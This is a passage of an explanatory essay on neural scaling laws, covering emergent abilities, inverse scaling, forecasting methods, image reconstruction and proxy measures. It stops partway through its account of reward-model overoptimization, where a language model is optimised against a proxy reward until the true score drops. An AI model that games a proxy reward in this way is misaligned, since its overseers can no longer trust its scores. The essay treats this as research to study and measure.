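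The small differences in slope are less convincing. The MoS-Transformer beat the ordinary transformer at all five sizes, by 0.04 or 0.05 at each of the four largest, which looks more like a constant advantage than a difference in slope. Its fitted slope is apparently lower because its lead was bigger at the smallest size and its largest version used 75% more compute. Some of the large differences also have other explanations. The Switch Transformer had a slope of only 0.23, but Tay and colleagues warned that they had scaled its largest version badly. They also used an unusual version of ALBERT that shared parameters between the half of the model that reads text and the half that writes it.

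Every architecture was trained with the same optimizer and type of learning-rate schedule, without separate tuning for each size. Such settings can distort a slope, as Porian and colleagues later showed for OpenAI's scaling law. The results are therefore good evidence that a poor choice of architecture can make the slope shallower, but weaker evidence of how much shallower.

None of the ten alternatives had a steeper slope against compute than the transformer. This would be expected if the data limits how steep the slope can be and the transformer already reaches that limit, but ten is a small sample. Cagnetta and colleagues leave open whether an undiscovered class of architectures could have larger exponents. In an artificial language with a simple hierarchy, convolutional networks did better than transformers because their design suited the language's structure.

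Changing the data may also steepen the curve. Cagnetta and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Sorscher and colleagues in which careful selection of training examples made error fall faster than a power law. An exponent measured on one collection of text therefore need not limit what a developer can achieve with a better collection.

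## From lower loss to new abilities

A scaling law predicts loss, but people use language models for downstream tasks such as writing programs and answering exam questions. OpenAI tried to forecast both loss and task performance when it trained GPT-4. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company predicted the loss by fitting a power law with an irreducible term to smaller models, each trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any results from that run. GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's internal code was very close to the prediction.

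The downstream task was HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. OpenAI found that the pass rates of small models followed

−(average log of pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

where C is training compute and α and k are fitted constants. Its researchers extrapolated this curve from models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Pass rates near zero are hard to estimate, and they left out the 15 hardest problems. They sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast was very accurate for the one group whose results they charted and almost as good for the others, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

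OpenAI registered these predictions before training finished, which makes them much stronger evidence than a curve fitted afterwards. But they covered problems that far smaller models could sometimes solve. Performance is harder to predict on tasks where small models seem to fail completely.

### Abilities that appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Scores for such an ability stay near chance over several orders of magnitude of compute and then climb steeply. GPT-3 models could hardly add three-digit numbers until they reached 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. On the MMLU exam questions, models with up to about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while some with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

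Results on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, bear on the choice between scale and new methods. GPT-3 scored no better than chance. OpenAI suspected the architecture or the training objective, and suggested trying a model that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later scored above chance with the ordinary one-directional design and about eight times GPT-3's compute.

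Some methods also help only above a certain scale. Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps, beat ordinary prompting only in models trained with about 10^23 FLOP or more. Fine-tuning on written instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks but helped much larger ones. A researcher who tried either method on a small model would have had good reason to drop it.

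These thresholds are not fixed. Another team soon got instruction tuning to work at 11 billion parameters with a different architecture. On 14 tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA, both more than twice its size, did not. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data and architectural differences as possible reasons.

### The choice of metric

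Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the way researchers score answers creates most of these jumps. A model with a given loss per token picks the right token with a probability of about e^(−loss). If an answer has L tokens, all of them must be right and errors are independent, then

accuracy ≈ (probability of one right token)^L

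For a ten-token answer, this gives:

| Loss per token | Probability that a token is right | Expected wrong tokens | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.89 | 0.41 | 5.9 | 0.01% |
| 0.45 | 0.64 | 3.6 | 1.2% |
| 0.22 | 0.80 | 2.0 | 11% |
| 0.11 | 0.90 | 1.0 | 35% |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |

The loss roughly halves from each row to the next, so if it follows a power law toward zero, each step requires multiplying compute by about the same factor. The number of wrong tokens falls steadily, but the share of fully correct answers stays near zero for the first two rows and then rises sharply. With only 100 test questions, the model in the first row would almost certainly score zero, and the one in the second row would get about one question right.

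Schaeffer and colleagues checked this with four models from the GPT-3 family on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. The jumps disappeared when they scored answers by the number of wrong tokens. When they kept the all-or-nothing score but added many more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed for BIG-bench tasks had been measured with one of two all-or-nothing scores. Finally, they created an apparent jump in small image-reconstruction networks, which improved smoothly with size, by counting only the images reconstructed to within a fixed error.

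The formula also helps to explain why OpenAI's forecast worked. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

−log(accuracy) ≈ L × loss

so if the loss on an answer follows a power law, the negative log of accuracy follows one with the same exponent. OpenAI fitted a curve of this form to its pass rates. The match is only approximate for programming, where many different programs can be right and one error makes others more likely.

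### What the metric leaves unexplained

The jump still matters to users when the score is changed, because a sum with one wrong digit is usually useless. The formula also doesn't predict when a model's accuracy per token will start to rise on a particular task. Wei and colleagues had considered the metric explanation in 2022 and called it "at best an incomplete explanation", partly because jumps also occur on multiple-choice tests, which don't require long answers in which errors can build up.

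Schaeffer and colleagues argued that multiple-choice scoring can also make gradual improvement look sudden, because a model gets full credit as soon as the right option becomes the most probable, even if its probability has risen only gradually. For LaMDA, the jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the probabilities themselves. But Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, used the same score on MMLU and on C-Eval, a similar test in Chinese, and still found that performance began to improve only once pretraining loss had dropped below a certain level.

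The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists other tasks where a discontinuity remains even after changing the metric, including modular arithmetic and transliteration from the phonetic alphabet. It also questions the test that Schaeffer's team used to detect emergence, in which the total improvement is divided by the typical step between models. If four models of increasing size score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the result is 85/10 = 8.5, which is too low to count as emergent despite the jump from 20% to 90%.

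Some thresholds come from the network's architecture. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes an artificial retrieval task that a transformer cannot solve without a minimum number of layers. Random variation between training runs can also look like a threshold. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), small models trained on addition, each from a different random starting point, fell into separate clusters of good and bad results, even when measured by a continuous score, the loss on the worst token. A researcher who does only one training run at each size could easily mistake a lucky run for a new ability.

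The metric explanation accounts for many published examples but does not hold as a general rule. Schaeffer and colleagues never claimed that it did, and they wrote that large models might still have emergent abilities. The 92% figure shows which scores researchers had used, not that every one of those jumps would vanish under another score. Sudden learning and smooth scaling can also coexist, as in the puzzle experiment by Michaud and colleagues.

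### Tasks on which larger models do worse

Performance can also fall as loss improves, which is called inverse scaling. For *Inverse Scaling* (2023), McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues ran a public contest to find examples, with a grand prize valued at $100,000. They tested the entries on several families of models spanning five orders of magnitude of compute, including some that entrants could not see. Of 99 submissions, 11 won third prizes and none met the standard for a higher one. People agreed with the official answers at least 98% of the time, so the questions were clear and the labels reliable.

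McKenzie and colleagues proposed four causes:

- **Strong memories.** Asked to repeat a sentence containing the misspelling "prios", larger models were more likely to correct it to "priors".
- **Imitation of human mistakes.** Larger models did worse at a form of logic that people often get wrong in writing: if P implies Q, and Q is false, then P is false.
- **An easier task in the way.** When the researchers inserted "not" into ordinary questions, some models answered the original question.
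- **Misleading examples.** In one task, models had to judge whether a bet was wise. In every example in the prompt, the wise bets had also won, so a model could learn to judge by the outcome.

Most of these trends did not last. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested PaLM, whose largest version was trained with about five times the compute of any model in the contest. As the models grew, performance still fell on four of the 11 tasks, fell and then rose on six, and rose throughout on one. GPT-4 also reversed the trend on the betting task. Wei and colleagues think that small models can do neither the real task nor the easier one, medium models do the easier one, and large models learn to ignore it. They did not test this directly, but adding one worked example to the prompt made the trends on the four remaining tasks U-shaped or flat, as one would expect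 if the models had misunderstood what to do.

A U-shaped curve still makes it hard to forecast from small models, because performance falls before it rises. The later rise also doesn't guarantee success. On several tasks, the largest PaLM model remained close to chance or did no better than the smallest. On one contest task, which tested whether a model would ignore instructions hidden in its input, performance instead rose and then fell.

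Inverse scaling also occurs in newer models. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports it on 3.9% to 11.3% of the problems in several standard benchmarks, across the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families. Because these problems were selected by their results, some probably reflect chance, and the average size of the effect is likely exaggerated.

### How many tasks are predictable

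*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) estimated how common such irregularities are. It re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found only 18 (39%) on which scores improved along a simple, smooth curve as loss fell. On the others, performance got worse, changed direction, jumped, was very noisy or had no visible trend.

The choice of text for measuring loss could change which training data looked better. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, on a test of questions about a passage. The RedPajama models scored higher than C4 models with the same loss on C4, but lower than C4 models with the same loss on computer code.

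A second study included ten of the same tasks and found different trends for three of them. Scores on a common-sense test changed direction in the study that offered fewer answer choices and improved smoothly in the other. On a set of yes-or-no questions, the second study found no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. Some of the 28 irregular tasks might therefore become predictable in a better experiment. The 39% fairly describes that one set of experiments but is too uncertain to apply to tasks in general.

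An ability can depend on loss even if nobody can forecast it. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) relies on an earlier finding that models trained on the same data have the same abilities whenever they have the same loss, even if their architectures, training settings or tokenizers differ. If this holds, researchers can fairly compare two architectures by loss alone, without knowing what abilities a given loss will bring. The finding does not hold when the data changes, as the C4 and RedPajama results show.

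Such comparisons need careful tuning, especially for small models. Lourie's team tried to fit a scaling law to models with 4 to 34 million parameters. With 4 settings tried at each scale, no law was visible, and with 16 they could not estimate one reliably. The law appeared with 64, and the estimate became accurate with 256. They then applied this lesson to an old dispute over where to place normalisation, the step that rescales numbers inside a transformer. In their small models, placing it before each block's main computation worked better as size grew, which matches the choice the field had taken years to settle on. They knew the answer in advance, but the result suggests that small experiments could settle some disputes that researchers now leave to fashion.

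### Curves with bends, and learned forecasts

One repair is to let the curve bend. Ethan Caballero and colleagues proposed broken neural scaling laws in 2022. With a single bend, the formula is

error = a + b × x^(−c₀) × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁ × f)

where x is the scale, a is the irreducible error, d is the position of the bend and f sets how gradual it is. Well below d, the exponent is c₀, and well above it, c₀ + c₁. If c₀ is 0.05 and c₁ is 0.20, a tenfold increase in scale cuts the reducible error by 11% before the bend and by 44% after it. More bends can be added by multiplying in more brackets, and a negative c₁ lets the error rise again.

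In *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026) extended the formula to several inputs at once, including parameters, data, training steps and learning rate. They fitted it to smaller runs and compared its predictions for larger ones with those of five other formulas. The new formula was the most accurate on 14 of 23 image tasks and 8 of 9 language tasks. On the average of eight tests of common sense and reading, its typical error was about 1.3%, against 4.5% for the formula DeepMind used for Chinchilla. The runners-up were simplified versions of the new formula and were nearly as accurate on some tasks.

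Caballero and colleagues also showed that a good fit to past results proves little, because with enough bends their formula and its simplified versions can all match any smooth curve. To predict what happens beyond a bend, researchers must fit the formula to runs close enough to that bend. In one demonstration, the formula predicted success on a puzzle where training had at first brought no visible progress, but each data point was an average over more than 100 runs, which would be too expensive for a large language model.

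Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a small neural network to forecast a model's scores instead of using a formula. The network learned from 144 training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters. It predicted a new model's scores for the last 80% of training from its scores over the first 20% and its loss on individual tokens. Over 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the usual S-shaped curve, even though the researchers gave that curve the model's true future loss. The network also correctly predicted which of two models would finish with the better score 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the curve.

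About 90% of the gain came from using the early scores, and 10% from the token losses. The network also did well on models up to 12 times larger than those it had learned from, and on one that was not a pure transformer. Broken scaling laws did worse than the plain S-curve on six of ten groups of tasks in this comparison, so their advantage depends on the setting. Hu and colleagues cite Sutton's bitter lesson, since a method that learned from data had beaten formulas designed by people. But their forecasting problem is easier than the one OpenAI faced with GPT-4, because the network forecasts the rest of a run that has already begun and needs scores from that model.

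### Ord's paradox

If abilities improved only in proportion to loss, scaling would be a very poor investment. In his Forethought essay, Ord defines accuracy as one divided by loss. With OpenAI's 2020 exponent of 0.05, compute then grows as the twentieth power of accuracy. Computer scientists rarely call a problem tractable if the compute it needs grows faster than about the third power, so a twentieth power looks like brute force. He argues that better algorithms have not changed this, because they lower the constant but not the exponent. Paradoxically, AI has still improved impressively.

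Part of the answer is that small drops in loss can accompany large gains in ability. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are an example. The losses below are the approximate figures that Aubard gave after OpenAI published its models' losses in November 2026, and the test scores come from OpenAI's 2023 report:

| Measure | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on OpenAI's code (Aubard) | about 0.99 | about 0.91 |
| MMLU exam questions | 70.0% | 86.4% |
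| HumanEval programming problems | 48.1% | 67.0% |
| US bar exam, points out of 400 | 213 | 298 |
| US bar exam, percentile | about 10th | about 90th |

On these figures, loss fell by about 8%, while the share of wrong answers on MMLU fell by more than half. Differences in later training may explain some of the gap, although OpenAI found that training GPT-4 on human feedback hardly changed its exam results. The two bar exam rows describe the same performance, but the improvement looks much bigger in percentiles than in points. How poor the returns seem therefore depends on the measure of ability as well as the loss.

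Average loss can hide a large change on the few tokens that matter for a task. Suppose one token in a thousand requires working out a sum, and a model's loss on those tokens falls from 3 to 0.1. Its probability of giving the right token rises from 5% to 90%, but its average loss falls by only 0.003.

Another common reply, that small gains per token compound over a long answer, works only when loss on the relevant tokens falls much faster than average loss. Under Schaeffer and colleagues' formula, the longest answer that a model gets entirely right half the time is 0.69/loss tokens. That length is proportional to Ord's accuracy, so if loss on the task fell as slowly as average loss, doubling the length would take a million times the compute.

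Ord also points to diminishing returns in ability itself. OpenAI's chart for its reasoning model o1 shows scores on a hard school mathematics competition rising in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, so each extra point requires multiplying the compute by the same factor. He accepts that profits and other real-world effects may grow much faster than such scores, which would make the spending worthwhile. He also thinks a learning method with far better returns is possible, because people become generally intelligent without reading an entire internet. Such a method would change the exponent, but none of the alternatives to the transformer that Tay and colleagues tested improved it.

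## Problems with no unique answer

A sum or an exam question usually has one right answer, and a model either gives it or doesn't. Many practical problems are less clear-cut. In 1902 the French mathematician Jacques Hadamard proposed three conditions for a well-posed problem: a solution exists, it is unique, and it changes little when the data change little. A problem that fails any of these is ill-posed. Two equations with two unknowns can illustrate each failure:

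- If x + y = 2 and x + y = 3, no pair of numbers satisfies both equations.
- If x + y = 2 and 2x + 2y = 4, the equations repeat each other, and infinitely many pairs fit, including (1, 1), (0, 2) and (−5, 7).
- If x + y = 2 and x + 1.001y = 2.001, the only solution is (1, 1). Changing 2.001 to 2.002 moves it to (0, 2), so an error of 0.05% in one measurement gives a completely different answer.

Strictly speaking, the last pair of equations is still well-posed, because the solution changes continuously with the measurement, though by 1,000 times as much. With infinitely many unknowns, as in recovering a continuous image, there may be no limit to how much a tiny measurement error can change the solution.

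People have to add information to choose one answer when many fit. Someone who knows that x and y are usually similar can pick (1, 1) as the answer to x + y = 2. A neural network can learn this kind of information from solved examples, so more examples might keep improving its answers.

### What extrapolation takes for granted

Researchers who extend a scaling curve to larger runs assume that the data distribution and the measure of error will stay the same, and that the inputs contain enough information to learn the target.

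Whether a scaling law holds can depend on the data used to test the model. *Scaling Vision Transformers for Functional MRI with Flat Maps* (2025) describes models trained to fill in hidden parts of brain-activity recordings. On held-out recordings from the same collection, the loss followed a strict power law in the amount of training data. On a different collection, more training data still helped, but the power law did not fully hold.

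The exponent also depends on the measure of error, as Hestness and colleagues found when they counted the top five guesses instead of one. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) adds that the exponent can change with how researchers preprocess the data, and so is not necessarily a universal property of the data.

When the input fits more than one answer, a model's average error can't fall below a certain level. Suppose the true pair is (0, 2) half the time and (2, 0) the other half, and a model is given only that x + y = 2. The answer (1, 1) minimises its average squared error but is never right. Both numbers are off by 1 every time, however many examples the model has trained on. In images, this kind of averaging produces blur.

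A model that outputs probabilities can avoid the averaging by giving each pair a probability of 50%. *Scaling Learned Image Compression Models up to 1 Billion* (2025) divides such a model's expected loss into the entropy of the data, which is irreducible, and the gap between the model's probabilities and the true ones. An infinitely large model could in principle close that gap.

Language models have this kind of target, so their loss can keep falling toward a fixed floor. The ambiguity becomes a problem again when someone needs a single answer, such as an image of a patient's brain.

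### A slowdown in image reconstruction

*Scaling Laws For Deep Learning Based Image Reconstruction* (Klug and Heckel, 2022) measures how much additional training data helps with three problems in which many images are compatible with the same input. In denoising, a network removes random noise that was added to a photograph. In accelerated magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), it reconstructs a brain scan from a quarter of the usual measurements, which would let patients spend less time in the scanner. In super-resolution, it doubles the height and width of a small photograph.

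They mainly used the U-Net, a common network for turning one image into another, and also tried SwinIR, a transformer, on denoising. They scaled the networks along with the data, up to about 500 million parameters for MRI. Quality rose steeply at first and then more slowly:

| Task and network | Training images | Early exponent | Later exponent | Where gains slowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising, U-Net | 100–100,000 | 0.0048 | 0.0019 | About 6,000 images |
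| Denoising, SwinIR | 100–100,000 | 0.0050 | 0.0017 | A few thousand |
| MRI, U-Net | 50–50,000 | 0.0072 | 0.0026 | 2,500–5,000 |
| Super-resolution, U-Net | 100–600,000 | 0.0075 | 0.0029 | 30,000–60,000 |

These exponents describe how a quality score grows, so they are not comparable with the exponents for language-model loss. For the photographs, the score was the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), measured in decibels (dB). PSNR is already logarithmic, so a gain of 10 dB cuts the mean squared error to a tenth. The denoising U-Net reached about 32 dB. At that level, ten times the data adds about 0.35 dB at the early exponent (an 8% cut in squared error) and 0.14 dB at the later one (a 3% cut).

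Klug and Heckel concluded that even millions of images would bring little improvement. If performance kept improving at the rates seen with larger training sets, super-resolution would need 1.6 billion images to gain another 1 dB. The U-Net would need about 150 million images to denoise as well as the best SwinIR, which was trained on 100,000. For denoising, a better architecture helped more than any realistic increase in data would.

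A slowdown like this can happen without a break in the power law. Klug and Heckel fitted their curves to the whole score without subtracting the irreducible error, and such curves flatten as the error approaches that limit.

They showed mathematically how such a floor arises in a simplified denoiser. Each number in the signal has a variance of 1, and the noise has a variance of σ². The denoiser multiplies the noisy number by a constant w, which gives an expected squared error of

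(1 − w)² + w²σ²

The first term is the damage to the signal and the second is the noise that remains. The best choice is w = 1/(1 + σ²), which leaves an error of σ²/(1 + σ²). The denoiser must also learn which directions in the data contain signal, and the error from learning them imperfectly shrinks roughly as 1/D. Once that error is small compared with σ²/(1 + σ²), more examples hardly help. When Klug and Heckel reduced the noise, the later exponent for real photographs rose from 0.0019 to 0.0026, which is consistent with this account.

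SwinIR achieved a lower error than the U-Net with the same number of training images, so noise cannot be the whole explanation. The U-Net's design was at least partly responsible, and widening the network did not help. In one brain scan, every U-Net missed a fine detail, even the one trained on the most data. Klug and Heckel could not tell whether a better model would have found the detail or whether the only trace of it was in the missing measurements.

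### More varied data

Klug and Heckel tested their networks only on images from the same source as the training images, and noted that larger and more varied collections might still help with images from other sources. In *Robustness of Deep Learning for Accelerated MRI*, Lin and Heckel (2023) found that networks trained on a mix of scanners and body parts did at least as well on unfamiliar scans as networks trained on the best single source, and did no worse on familiar ones.

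Recent studies have also found larger gains from data. In *MosaicMRI* (2026), a varied collection of muscle, bone and joint scans, ten times the training data raised PSNR by 1.66 dB for a U-Net and 3.88 dB for a transformer. Researchers comparing the two on a tenth of the data would therefore have underestimated the transformer.

The MRI system in *SDUM* (2025) gained 0.33 dB when its training set grew from 40% to 80% of the available data, and another 0.13 dB when it grew to 100%. The second step added only a quarter more data, so the gain per doubling rose from 0.33 dB to about 0.40 dB.

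Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EUReCA*, reconstructed three-dimensional CT scans from a few X-ray views. They increased the training set from 250 scans to 9,804 and trained each model until it stopped improving. PSNR rose by about 0.9 dB for each tenfold increase in data and had not levelled off. They trained only one model at each size, and the points scattered around the fitted line, so a mild slowdown could have gone unnoticed.

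Better measurements improved the images more than additional training data did. With 10 views per patient, the 39-fold increase in training scans raised PSNR by 1.32 dB, while doubling the views to 20 raised the final system's PSNR by 1.59 dB. Four views spread over 135 degrees also gave a better result than 15 views within 90 degrees, because closely spaced views leave the same parts of the image undetermined.

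Shang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test so far in *Physics-based simulation unlocks scaling laws for generalizable MRI reconstruction*, using up to 1.1 million examples of simulated MRI measurements made from ordinary photographs. They used two colour channels of each photograph as the two components of an MRI signal, calculated what a randomly generated set of receiver coils would detect, added noise and deleted most of the measurements. The error fell approximately as a power law in both data and network size. Larger networks also did better on real scans from several unfamiliar sources, up to 567 million parameters, the largest size they tried in this comparison.

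When Shang and colleagues trained on fastMRI, the public brain-scan dataset that Klug and Heckel used, larger networks brought no lasting improvement. They attribute this to a lack of variety, because fastMRI contained more examples than some of the simulated datasets on which larger networks did help. The slowdown Klug and Heckel found therefore still looks real for narrow data, but their forecast for millions of images does not extend to varied data and unfamiliar scanners.

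Shang and colleagues also had two radiologists judge reconstructions of 150 brain scans, made from less than a third of the measurements. The radiologists rated all the new system's images good enough for diagnosis, and none of those from a leading network trained on fastMRI. But the researchers had deleted measurements from complete scans, so they have yet to show that the system works in scanners that actually skip them.

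The new system, a general-purpose transformer, beat a network with the physics of MRI built in, even when both were trained on the simulated data. This fits Sutton's bitter lesson, but Brooks's objection also applies, because the researchers had built the physics into the simulator instead.

### Equal scores, different models

Training can also lack a unique answer. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data. They compare this to a system with more unknowns than equations.

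One of their examples is a simple model of an epidemic. Early on, the daily growth rate of cases is the number of people each patient infects per day minus 1/D, where D is the number of days a patient stays infectious. A disease that spreads to 0.2 people a day for 10 days and one that spreads to 0.6 people a day for 2 days both grow by 0.1 a day. But at the peak, about 15% of the population is infected at once with the 10-day disease, compared with about 1.5% for the 2-day disease. Counting early cases more accurately would not reveal which disease it is, but measuring how long patients stay infectious would.

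To look for the same problem in neural networks, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that differed only in their random numbers. They also prepared 30 copies of BiT, a larger network that had first trained on about 300 million images. The table gives average accuracy and standard deviation, in percent:

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
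| Ordinary | 75.9 ± 0.1 | 86.2 ± 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7 ± 2.4 | 55.5 ± 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 ± 0.8 | 46.2 ± 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 ± 0.7 | 51.5 ± 0.8 |

The 50 ResNet copies were almost equally accurate on ordinary images, but their accuracy varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated ones. Small differences in accuracy on ordinary images barely predicted which copies would do better on altered ones. A scaling curve of held-out error would show all 50 at almost the same point, so it cannot predict which of them a model trained on more data will resemble.

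Scale helped, since BiT was far more accurate on every kind of altered image. But its 30 copies still differed much more on altered images than on ordinary ones, even though they all started from the same pretrained network.

D'Amour and colleagues found similar variation in language models. They trained 100 versions of BERT, an early transformer, to judge how similar two sentences were. All the versions agreed about equally well with human ratings. But their associations of jobs with men or women matched US employment figures to very different degrees, with correlations from 0.3 to 0.7. Lourie, Cho and colleagues relied on the finding that models with the same training data and loss have the same abilities. The results from D'Amour and colleagues suggest that this finding may not hold for inputs unlike the training data, so developers need to test directly for the behaviour they want.

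### The wall that Coveney and Succi predicted

In *The wall confronting large language models* (2025), Coveney and Succi argue that scaling cannot make language models reliable enough for science. They compare the models with Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates a quantity by averaging random samples. Its error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples, an exponent of 0.5, so cutting the error tenfold takes 100 times as many samples. With an exponent of 0.1, which they consider generous for language models, the same cut would take 10^10 times the resources. With OpenAI's exponent of 0.05 for compute, it would take 10^20 times the compute.

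The arithmetic is right, but a tenfold cut in total loss is the wrong target. By DeepMind's published formula, Chinchilla's loss was about 1.94, of which 1.69 was irreducible, so even unlimited resources could lower it by only 13%. The reducible part falls with compute at an exponent of 0.155 to 0.178, so cutting that part tenfold would take about 400,000 to 3 million times the compute, far less than 10^20 times.

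Monte Carlo also has an easier task than a language model, because it averages a quantity that scientists already know how to calculate, while a language model has to learn an unknown function. Simulations that divide space into a grid do much worse than Monte Carlo when there are many dimensions. Their exponent is p/d, where d is the number of dimensions and p is typically 2. Coveney and Succi themselves note that an exponent of 0.1 beats a grid method above 20 dimensions. In 1,000 dimensions, their estimate for a text of 100 words, the grid's exponent would be 0.002, and cutting the error tenfold would take 10^500 times as many grid points.

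They suggest that the exponents are small because transformers turn inputs that follow a bell curve into outputs with more extreme values, which take more samples to average out. But they do not derive an exponent from this idea. Cagnetta and colleagues used the statistics of text to predict exponents close to the measured ones, without assuming that transformers do this.

Coveney and Succi's other explanation is that spurious correlations swamp true ones as datasets grow. They draw on a 2017 argument by Cristian Calude and Giuseppe Longo about strings of n binary digits. At most a fraction 2^(−κn) of these strings are regular enough to be shortened by a proportion κ. With κ = 0.13 and n = 1,024, that is less than one string in 10^39. Coveney and Succi treat this fraction as the ratio of true to spurious correlations.

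The calculation covers all possible strings, almost all of which are random noise, but human text is not a random sample of them. A larger dataset contains more accidental patterns, but each one is weaker. The chance correlation between two unrelated quantities is typically about 0.1 in 100 examples and 0.001 in a million. A model that relied on such patterns would also do badly on held-out text, yet loss on held-out text has kept falling as training sets have grown.

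A more serious problem arises when a correlation is real in the data but useless or harmful in practice. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Held-out images from the same clinics would contain the same marks, so lowering the held-out error or adding more such images would not correct the mistake. On this point, Coveney and Succi are right that more data cannot replace an understanding of the problem.

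Coveney and Succi's conclusion that scientific reliability is intractable has not held up. They assume that models become reliable only by lowering their loss, although they concede that loss is not a true measure of error and that a model can correct mistakes it makes while reasoning. In Ivanov's comparison, newer open models did better than older ones with the same pretraining loss, and GPT-4 made less than half as many errors as GPT-3.5 on the MMLU exam questions, although its loss was only about 8% lower.

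Transformers can also make accurate scientific measurements. Shang and colleagues used their transformer to measure how quickly two chemical signals in a calf muscle recovered after exercise, with less than a fifth of the usual MRI data. The model gave recovery times of 282 and 432 seconds, compared with 279 and 429 from the complete scans.

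## Problems with no agreed measure of success

Researchers can check a reconstructed brain scan against a complete one. Many of the goals that people set for AI offer nothing comparable. In his 1997 textbook *Machine Learning*, the computer scientist Tom Mitchell wrote that a well-posed learning problem needs a class of tasks, a measure of performance and a source of experience. A program learns if its performance on the tasks, by that measure, improves with the experience. Hadamard's conditions concern the solution to a problem, while Mitchell's definition concerns how anyone would recognise a better one. The table applies it to two of his own examples and three vaguer goals:

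| Goal | Task | Measure | Experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing draughts | Choosing moves | Share of games won | Games against itself |
| Reading handwriting | Naming written words | Share named correctly | Labelled images |
| Good research judgement | Choosing projects | None that arrives in time | Past projects |
| Good policy | Choosing laws and budgets | Disputed | One history per country |
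| General intelligence | No agreed list | None agreed | Unclear |

A laboratory that picks one project out of ten may wait years to learn whether the project was worthwhile, and it never learns what the other nine would have produced. In policy, people disagree about what counts as success. Suppose one policy raises average income by 3% and pushes 1% of the population into poverty, while another raises income by 1% and lifts 1% out of poverty. Lower loss can improve forecasts of these outcomes, but even a perfect forecast would not settle which policy to choose, because that depends on how much weight people give to average income and to poverty.

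### No vertical axis

Without an agreed measure, researchers have to plot a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the goal, and any curve they fit describes the proxy. Lewis (2026) explains in *General capability* that to say progress is speeding up, or that one model was a bigger advance than another, researchers need a scale on which every unit means the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius always means the same amount of warming. Test scores don't have equal units in this sense, so someone who gets six out of ten in a maths test is not 50% better at maths than someone who gets four.

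Combining many tests does not solve the problem. The Epoch Capabilities Index assumes that a model's score on each benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1, scores of 27%, 50%, 73% and 88% are each one unit of capability apart. That equal spacing comes from the choice of curve, and Lewis points out that other curves fit about as well. If each benchmark could have a differently shaped curve, the scores would determine only the order of the models.

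Lewis thinks the choice of curve hardly changes the broad picture. He worries more that people design benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the time. If each new benchmark covered a narrower range of ability than the one before, an index could rise steadily while real progress slowed.

Scaling laws plot loss, which has a well-defined unit but measures only how well a model predicts text. Lewis compares it to reaction time in people, which correlates with intelligence but isn't proportional to it. Test scores rank models more reliably than they measure the gaps between them. A model that scores higher on a reasonable test is probably better at what the test is meant to measure, though even this can fail once a developer trains a model to score well on the test.

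### Training against a proxy

To train a chatbot on human feedback, developers ask people to compare pairs of answers. They train a second network, called a reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer, and then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as this training goes further.

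Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers treated its choices as the truth. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate it, then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

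They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, the proxy score is the reward. To track how far the model's answers had moved from their starting point, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n. Writing d for its square root, they found

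best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

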